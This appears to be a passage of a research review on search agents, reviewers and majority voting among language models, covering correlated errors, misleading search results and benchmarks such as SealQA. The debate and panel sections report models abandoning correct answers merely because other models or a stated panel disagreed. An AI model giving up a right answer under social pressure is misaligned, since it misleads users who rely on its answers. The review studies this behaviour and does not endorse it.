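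A model's failure to act on feedback is easier to identify when the feedback states exactly what to change. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count and a list of words to include. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

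Larger models didn't reliably succeed more often. Llama 3.1 8B finished 75.8% of the tasks, while Qwen3 32B finished 56.0%. On one set of length tasks where both models started from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 15.8%. Most failed attempts repeated at least one earlier draft word for word. Removing the earlier drafts and feedback from selected conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of breaking the repetition at the next step by 42 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 11.

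These percentages come from text-editing tasks, so they don't apply to trivia. But they suggest that the strongest models can now make precise corrections almost every time, while a small controller like the one in Workflow-R1 may fail to use even perfect advice. For a strong controller, recognising bad advice is the harder problem, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow a mistaken objection.

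### When agents abandon right answers

Debates between models show how often disagreement alone can lead models to abandon a right answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), three models first answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and could change their own. The table compares votes taken before and after this discussion, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

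| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Mistral 7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three copies of GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One copy of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten groups, including other mixtures of the three models, discussion lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) in all ten, on academic subjects (MMLU) in seven and on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) in four. Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too ready to agree.

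The mixed group in the last row gained 5.6 points on MMLU, so discussion can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. But GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU, 19 points more than the group scored after discussion.

Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why it is difficult to solve the problem by accepting helpful changes and blocking harmful ones. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that recognises harmful changes has to recognise right answers. An agent that could do that reliably would have little need for a reviewer.

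Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them that a panel had chosen differently. The models saw how many panel members chose each option, and sometimes how confident the members were, but no arguments. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from a hand to an ice cube, then switched to the opposite answer after reading that three others had chosen it.

Signals such as the model's stated confidence and its internal activity separated right from wrong first answers with scores between 0.64 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter that blocked about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.

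A panel that was unanimous on a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a divided one. Workflow-R1's controller has a single reviewer, which, like a unanimous panel, offers no dissenting view. When that reviewer rejects a draft, the controller gets a second opinion only if it requests one or searches again.

### What would make Review informative

A rejection can be useful even when it is often mistaken, provided that the agent responds to it sensibly. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and Review rejects 60% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones. It then rejects 12 wrong drafts and 16 right ones, so a rejected draft is still right 57% of the time. Dropping every rejected answer would discard more right answers than wrong ones, but the fall from 80% to 57% is a good reason to search again. A rejection lowers the chance that a draft is right whenever Review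 rejects a larger share of wrong drafts than of right ones, and leaves it unchanged if the shares are equal.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps if it knows things the answerer doesn't. Reitich shows both a case where the reviewer helps and one where it doesn't, using 500 arithmetic problems in which one model read another's worked solution and then solved the problem again.

| Model giving the final answer | Solution it read | Accuracy alone | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Final accuracy |
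|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

Even after its large gain, Mistral scored only 1.4 points higher than Llama 3.2 working alone. Asking the stronger model the question directly may therefore give most of the benefit of using it as a reviewer, with less computation.

In Workflow-R1, the controller and the executor are both Qwen2.5 models and were probably trained on much the same text. Without Search, the executor often reviews its own drafts. A more knowledgeable reviewer doesn't guarantee a better agent, since a much stronger executor barely raised the score of the version with Search.

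The clearest improvement would be to include the search results in the call to Review. This would probably help mainly by lowering b, since the reviewer would have less reason to reject a true answer that it doesn't remember. But more text isn't always better. In another test by Reitich, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. When it also received supporting material written by another model, it broke 100. The added text should therefore be evidence from a named source, not another model's recollection.

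Sharing the snippets wouldn't give the reviewer any facts that the controller lacked, although the larger model might read the snippets more accurately. If the search returned only obituaries of accompanists, neither model would know who directed *The Accompanist*. To correct that kind of error, the reviewer would need to run its own search, as Zeng and colleagues' checker does.

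## Do the votes fail together?

A vote can be more accurate than its individual voters even when none of them recognises a mistake, so it avoids the main weakness of a reviewer. But the theorem behind voting assumes that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Voting therefore helps less the more often the voters make the same mistake.

### How correlation weakens a vote

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is right. The variance of a single score is p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the scores of two votes. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total of n scores contains n terms of p(1 − p), one for each vote, and n(n − 1) terms of r · p(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of votes. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

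variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is 0, this is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r is positive, the variance never falls below r · p(1 − p), however many votes there are. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, converts this into an effective number of voters, meaning the number of independent votes whose share would vary by the same amount:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

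| Actual votes | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of votes can't exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.1 a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. Real correlations can be much higher. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites an estimate by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides about two votes' worth of independent information. By the formula, r is then about 0.44.

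The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. For example, two groups might answer yes-or-no questions. In the first, every voter has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 70% chance on the rest. In the second, every voter has an 82.5% chance on 16 questions out of 17 and a 40% chance on the remaining one. Both groups have an average accuracy of 80% and an r of 0.0625. With enough votes, the first group's majority gets every question right, while the second group's gets one in 17 wrong.

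Aksu proves the general rule for voters who share some common cause S, such as a misleading source, and err independently once S is fixed. Let p(S) be each voter's accuracy given S. As the number of votes grows, the share of right answers approaches p(S), so the majority is right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. The remaining error is therefore the probability that p(S) is below one half, and adding more votes does not remove it. If the common cause never pushes accuracy that low, correlation only makes the majority converge on the right answer more slowly. On open questions, where a plurality is enough to win, the vote fails when the common cause makes one wrong answer more popular than the right one.

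### Where shared errors come from

Agents that answer trivia can share errors for at least four reasons.

| What the voters share | What can happen | How to make the votes more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | every sample names Patrice Leconte | add models that fail on different questions |
| Training data | models from several companies repeat a popular misconception | check the answer against a source |
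| Prompt | every voter receives the misprint "Kevin Scale" | reword the question |
| Search results | every voter reads the same misleading snippet | run separate searches of different sources |

Sharing a model has the strongest measured effect on whether votes fail together. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. They measured latent correlation, which treats each yes or no as the result of a hidden score crossing a threshold. It is usually higher than r. Between repeated samples from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so the extra samples were almost copies.

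Between open models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains in an infinitely large majority:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Using different models helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. The decisions all had two options, and the formula assumes equally accurate voters.

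The effect of a shared prompt is harder to measure separately. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, but its analysis doesn't separate the two causes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) give an example of a faulty prompt in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* One question depended on a 2014 government resolution missing from the prompt, and all 15 models got it wrong.

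### Five agents and one misleading snippet

Suppose five agents have to name the director of *The Accompanist*, and all of them read the same top snippet, which wrongly credits Leconte. If each agent has a 70% chance of believing it and a 30% chance of correctly answering Claude Miller, the majority names Leconte 84% of the time. A single agent would do so 70% of the time, so the vote makes the error more likely.

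We can find the effect over many questions with an approach from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a "shared failure" state to a model of voting. In that state, every voter's error rate changes at once, but the voters still err independently. Suppose the top snippet is misleading for one question in five, as above, and agents are right 80% of the time on the other questions. The table treats all wrong answers to a question as the same.

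| | All agents read the same results | Each agent has separate results |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 70% | 70% |
| A majority of five is right | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| A very large majority is right | 80% | nearly 100% |
| A unanimous answer from five agents is wrong | 11.4% | 1.4% |

In the right-hand column, each agent has its own one-in-five chance of getting a misleading snippet. Five agents with separate results do better than any number of agents that share results. Sharing also makes agreement much less informative, because a unanimous answer is eight times as likely to be wrong.

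Separate searches can still return the same results, because a search engine will often rank the same page first for similar queries. Repeated attempts by Workflow-R1 would be especially likely to fail together, because they would share a controller, an executor, a prompt and a search engine.

Search agents miss the same questions far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In the BrowseComp-Plus test of retrieval-grounded voting, a single attempt by Tongyi-DeepResearch was right 59.2% of the time, but all eight attempts were wrong on 13.3% of the questions. If every attempt had the same independent 40.8% chance of failing, all eight would fail on fewer than one question in a thousand. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared search results, because the attempts also shared a model and a prompt, and some questions were harder than others.

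*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three different models that used the same packet of sources to settle bets on real events. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found figures in the sources that implied cuts of about $825 billion. But the sources did not explicitly confirm that the bill had become law. Each model treated that omission as decisive, and all three reached the same wrong answer without communicating. They shared a way of reading the evidence as well as the evidence. A separate search for the bill's final status might have supplied the missing fact.

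### A vote of 15 models on Colombian law

The Colombian test has 305 questions with four options each, which the models answered without web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

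That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6% individually, so the vote beat the average member by almost ten points. It beat 11 of the 15 models and lost to the four strongest. Shared errors probably account for part of that loss, but so does unequal ability, since Command R scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. With only three wrong options per question, models will also sometimes choose the same wrong answer by chance, and Manrique and colleagues don't estimate how often.

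They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they infer that the group "knows" the answers but can't extract them by voting. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Questions that every model misses

A vote can't choose an answer that none of its members proposed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit on every method that selects one of its members' answers. If β is the share of questions that all the members get wrong, the method's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers (which send each question to the model most likely to answer it) and AFlow's ScEnsemble, which returns one of its candidates word for word. It doesn't apply to an agent that can search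 again and find a new answer.

Researchers often report the average correlation between pairs of models instead, but that average doesn't determine β. The table shows two teams of three models, X, Y and Z, answering four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong models in team A | Wrong models in team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

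In both teams, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares exactly one error, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But β is 0 for team A and 25% for team B. A low β doesn't guarantee an accurate vote, either. Team A's majority gets only one question right, while team B's gets three, the most its limit allows.

Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 took the mathematics tests, and smaller groups took the others.

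| Test | Answer format | Questions | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 330 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard | open | 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | open | 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | four options | 130 | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, without the options | open | 79 | 12.7% |

On MATH-500, an estimate from pairwise correlations predicted that every model would miss the same question only 2.1% of the time, but the real figure was about 2.5 times as high. The counts are small, with 17 questions that every model missed on MATH-500 and 10 on the open version of GPQA, where the 95% range runs from 6.2% to 22.0%. Even so, the pairwise estimate was too low on both mathematics tests and on programming.

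The limit is often well above the best model's accuracy, but real systems can't achieve most of that gain. On MATH-500, the limit was 94.8% and the best model scored 83.6%. On an easier mix of tests, perfect routing among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the four routers that Chen tried captured almost none of this gain. One router, GPT-5 mini, read a summary of each model's strengths and then picked the same model for every question. Majority voting did worse, scoring below the best member of each trio by an average of 2 points on the easier mix and 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, across all 455 trios from the 15 models.

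### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Wrong answers do less harm to a vote when they are scattered across many different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether written reasoning makes them less scattered. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. The study also included four other models for comparison, and covered 1,171 problems and 74,944 samples in total.

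Althoubi's measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If five wrong answers to the pineapple question were "Margaret Thatcher" three times and two other names once each, C would be 6/20, or 30%.

| Test | Answer format | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
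|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% |
| AIME | open | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
| AMC | open | 22% → 25% | 16% → 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | four options | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% |

Wrong answers were more alike with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the problems they still got wrong might have been ones that tend to produce a particular mistake. Althoubi therefore compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode, and the effect remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

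Voting still helped reasoning models, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi tried to improve the vote by giving confident answers more weight, using seven methods with eight model set-ups on five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain count after correction for the number of comparisons, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. For the 8B model, a high probability for the words of the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Once the model has reasoned its way to a wrong answer, it can give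 that answer a high probability. Weights based on retrieved documents have done better for search agents, probably because they use information from outside the model.

### How far these results apply to open trivia

Multiple-choice tests make matching errors more common, because the models have only a few wrong options to choose from. Althoubi also cites a study by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options lowered the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than from knowledge. But multiple-choice tests also make it rarer for every model to be wrong, because at least one will usually guess correctly. This is why β on GPQA-Diamond was zero with the options and 12.7% without them. The Colombian test therefore probably exaggerates how often models would give the same wrong answer to an open question, and understates how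 often they would all miss it.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence on trivia. They tested their reasoning-tree auditor on 3,000 TriviaQA questions and the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set. Three agents built on small models answered each question, and an answer counted as right if it exactly matched the reference answer or an accepted alias. The last two rows of the table follow from the reported figures.

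| | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 59.9% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy when all three agents agreed | 77.1% | 37.6% |
| Questions that all three agents missed | 30.6% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer | 11% | 25% |

Agreement among the agents was informative, since accuracy was only 44.0% on TriviaQA questions where they disagreed. But it was far from proof of a correct answer. A system that answered only when all three agents agreed would still have answered one TriviaQA question in nine incorrectly, though some of those answers may have been correct but worded in a way that exact-match scoring rejected.

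The third row gives β for these three agents. All three missed 30.6% of the TriviaQA questions, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers could not have scored above 69.4%. If each agent had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all three would have missed 12.5%. No agent had the right answer in 76.2% of the vote's errors on TriviaQA and 83.1% of its errors on MuSiQue. In open trivia, then, a vote can fail more often because no agent has the right answer than because the vote picks the wrong one. More capable models would miss fewer questions, so these percentages don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

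### Choosing voters that fail differently

Defenders of voting can suggest choosing a more varied group. Chen found some support for this when the members were about equally accurate. On MMLU-Pro, three different models beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, and the advantage appeared in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between samples from one model. By the formula, three votes were worth about 1.6 independent votes in the mixed group and 1.2 in the single-model group. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

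Picking models from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring where they fail. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. They calculated how often both models accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, r also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

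A small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of a lower r. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives a false agreement rate of 9.8% when r is 0.36 and 8.2% when r is 0.26. If the new partner accepts 26% of false claims, the rate rises back to 9.8% with r still at 0.26.

### Knowing when to overturn a majority

Another reply is that an agent doesn't always have to follow the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate them for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Always siding with the dissenter would have sharply lowered accuracy, but a perfect rule for when to do so would have raised it from 74.3% to 84.3%.

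They trained a small classifier to find those cases from 22 features of the debate. The most useful were counts of how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Others recorded whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments, and eight came from GPT-4o's assessment of the debate.

| Method | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
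| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier succeeded because it rarely overruled the majority. GPT-4o recovered more right answers than the classifier did, but it overturned even more right answers that the majority had already chosen. A reviewer does harm in the same way when most drafts are right.

The 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests, using the same predictions they reported results on. With a single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.1 points. More than a third of the net gain came from grade-school mathematics, where the classifier overturned 11 majority answers and was right every time. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it gained three right answers and lost two.

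The auditor that Yang and colleagues tested on trivia achieved more. After training on other questions from the same sets, it raised accuracy from 59.9% to 63.4% on TriviaQA and from 29.8% to 34.2% on MuSiQue. A language model that only compared the three agents' answers and reasoning lowered TriviaQA accuracy to 58.5%. The trained auditor overturned the vote on about a quarter of the contested TriviaQA questions. Only 38.8% of those changes led to a right answer, but many of the others replaced one wrong answer with another, which left accuracy unchanged.

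## What happens when search returns little or conflicting evidence?

When several agents read the same misleading snippet, voting can select a wrong answer. Before the vote, each agent has to decide whether to believe the snippet, search again or give up. The best choice depends on what is wrong with the results.

### Four kinds of poor results

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results for 458 questions and labelled how the sources disagreed. The first example below comes from the *Some Like It Hot* transcript, and three others come from this collection.

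| Kind | Example | Likely mistake at the next step | Better next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | pages about the film mention "a mob hit" without naming it | fill the gap from memory | search for the guess together with the film's title |
| Off-topic | a search for where peaches come from finds praise for a farm in California | take the farm as the answer | reword the query to ask where the fruit originated |
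| Outdated | pages count 35, 37 and 38 countries with same-sex marriage | take the first or most frequent number | compare the dates and look for a newer page |
| Conflicting | pages date season 5 of *Prison Break* to 4 April and 30 May 2017 | pick the date that sounds more plausible | find out why the dates differ |

Off-topic results are usually the easiest to notice. Outdated ones are harder, because an old page may have been correct when it was published. The two *Prison Break* dates conflict because the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. An agent that searches again may find a page with both dates. If Workflow-R1's controller sent the two dates to ScEnsemble instead, the executor would have to choose between them from memory.

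Snippets can also make sources seem to disagree when they don't. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a car. The researchers therefore gave models longer passages from the pages. Workflow-R1's controller, which can't open pages, could resolve such a conflict only by finding a better snippet.

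### SealQA: questions written to mislead a search

Six researchers spent eight months writing SealQA, and each question took more than an hour on average. Pham and colleagues required every question to sound natural, have a single answer and come with at least one web page supporting that answer. At least two graduate-level reviewers and an expert checked each question. The writers kept revising a question until several models failed it repeatedly.

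One question is which two countries share the longest continuous border. The usual answer is Canada and the United States, but Alaska's border is separate from the rest, so the correct answer is Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5 gave the usual answer without searching, on the grounds that the fact was stable. Another question is which award Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio most recently won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results mention the 2018 Turing Award, but the correct answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

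The core set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions. Pham and colleagues tried each one 10 to 15 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web access. They kept only the questions that every model got wrong every time. GPT-4.1 scores 0% on SEAL-0 because of this selection, so the score doesn't measure its general ability. A wider set, SEAL-HARD, has 254 questions, including the core 111.

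The writers also labelled each question by the search results they expected. "Conflicting" results mix correct and misleading answers, while "unhelpful" results contain no correct answer. The percentages work out to 144 conflicting and 110 unhelpful questions in SEAL-HARD.

| Model | Unhelpful, without search | Conflicting, without search | Unhelpful, with search | Conflicting, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
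| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| o3-mini | 10.9% | 13.9% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 15.3% | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 36.4% | 38.9% | 62.7% | 64.6% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful search results hurt more than conflicting ones. With search, 18 of the 19 models they tested scored lower on questions with unhelpful results than on questions with conflicting results. But so did all 17 models they tested without search, so the questions with unhelpful results were probably harder to begin with. Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by almost the same amount on both kinds of question (11.8 points with unhelpful results and 11.1 with conflicting ones), and it raised GPT-5's score by about 26 points on both.

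GPT-5's 62.7% also shows that "unhelpful" applies only to the search results the writers expected. An agent that breaks the question into parts or rewords it may find pages that the obvious query misses.

### Why search halved DeepSeek-R1's score

On SEAL-HARD, search raised GPT-5's score from 37.8% to 63.8% but cut DeepSeek-R1's from 22.4% to 11.0%, or from 57 correct answers to 28. GPT-5 wrote its own queries in ChatGPT and could search again, whereas DeepSeek-R1 received Google results in its prompt through a method called FreshPrompt and had to answer from those results.

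DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy mostly on questions it could already answer. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on questions whose answers usually change within a year. The overall accuracy of a later release of the same model fell less, from 19.3% to 15.4%.

GPT-4.1 allows a more direct comparison of the two ways to search. ChatGPT's built-in search raised GPT-4.1's score by 5.5 points, while FreshPrompt lowered it by 0.4. Workflow-R1's search method falls between these two, because its controller can reword a query but reads only snippets.

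### More reasoning, more attempts and human searchers

Spending longer on a question did not reliably help. The table shows scores on SEAL-0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any of five attempts at medium effort was correct.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 9% |
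| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% | not tested |

Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives misleading results more chances to influence the answer. In one example that fits this idea, o3 was asked how often an American team had won a university programming contest since 1997. Its output included a win by MIT in 2022, but its final answer was zero. But the scores are too close to test the idea, because one question is worth 0.9 points and each step in o4-mini's decline is a single question.

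Five attempts roughly tripled the chance of finding an answer, but o4-mini still missed about five questions in six every time.

People also find the questions hard. Five researchers who had not helped write SealQA answered 50 SEAL-HARD questions, with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. On the same questions, o3 scored 28.0%. The researchers then received five web pages per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. Their average rose only to 50.4%, so finding the right page was only part of the difficulty.

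Models had similar trouble even when they received only a document that contained or implied the answer. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%, DeepSeek-R1 49.2% and o3-mini 56.7%. Many questions require counting entries in a table or noticing an unusual condition, so a model can read the right page and still answer incorrectly. Adding misleading documents made this worse for weaker models. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

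### SealQA scores in 2026

In 2025, the best score Pham and colleagues reported on SEAL-0 was GPT-5's 43.2%. Much smaller models have since passed it. The search agent in *Bathys* (2026) has 9 billion parameters and scored 61.3%, while the model it started from scored 28.8%. Another agent of the same size, from *Glasseek* (2026), scored 50.0%, which was higher than GPT-5.2's score.

Controlling the search better also helps, and it doesn't require retraining the model. *EvoSkill* (2026) names stopping too early as the main difficulty in SealQA. Its system learned written instructions that require an agent to try other readings of a term, check several sources and look for gaps before answering. With these instructions, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 improved from 26.6% to 38.7%. *Seer* (2026) instead uses a simulator to compare up to 32 possible next steps before the agent takes one. This raised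 the score of a 397-billion-parameter agent from 31.5% to 40.5%.

Some of the progress may come from exposure to the test. SealQA's questions and answers have been public since 2025, and Pham and colleagues warned that agents with web access could find the dataset. The test is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Bathys's score of 61.3% is about 52% to 70%. Its 32-point gain over its starting model is still too large to be due to chance.

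These scores don't include the strongest models of late 2026, but a different test gives some indication of how newer models perform. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.9% on a set of 41 prompts with "clean" evidence and 78.9% with "buried" evidence, a difference of one or two answers.

### Misled with the right page in hand

When an agent gets a question wrong, the fault may lie in its search or in how it read the results. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using 144 questions whose answers change quickly, 64 of them from SealQA. They first checked whether the agent had found all the evidence it needed. Then they reran the model with only the correct documents. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back and ran it again.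 If it then failed, that meant the extra results had distracted it.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in the test, failed mainly because they got distracted. They often found the right evidence and then followed something else. On the SealQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%. The questions are probably the 64 fast-changing ones in SEAL-HARD, on which GPT-5 scored 53.1% in 2025. If so, these early 2026 models barely did better than GPT-5, although the correct answers may have changed since.

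Hu and colleagues then gave three models fixed sets of documents, so that changes in search results could not affect the outcome.

| Model | Correct documents only | With outdated documents | With outdated and off-target documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.8% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2% | 56.8% | 51.4% |

Outdated pages did limited harm, apparently because the models could often pick the most recent page. This fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question. For example, an agent might be asked who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. A page from before February 2024 gives an outdated answer, two sound engineers tied on four wins. A 2026 page names Taylor Swift, but only as the leader among artists, so an agent that relies on the newest page would wrongly answer "Taylor Swift".

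When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on correct and outdated documents but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, so the models were using the dates as well as the content. This is sensible if the dates are reliable, but a snippet may have no date or show only when someone last edited the page.

Hu and colleagues tested a possible remedy, an extra operator that sorts or filters the documents before the model answers. They tried three versions, which ranked documents by relevance and date, discarded unsuitable ones, or listed each document's answer beside its date and source. With the documents in the last column of the table, none helped all three models. Filtering raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score by 4.5 points but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 2.8 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 3.5. A filtering step can discard the right page, just as a reviewer can reject a correct draft.

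### Searching for answers that don't exist

SealQA rewards persistence because every question has an answer, even if it is "no one". Other questions can't be answered no matter how long an agent searches. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and paired each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one.

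| Problem | Unanswerable question | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| The premise is false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Information is missing | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

In a test of nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions from about 54% to 48%.

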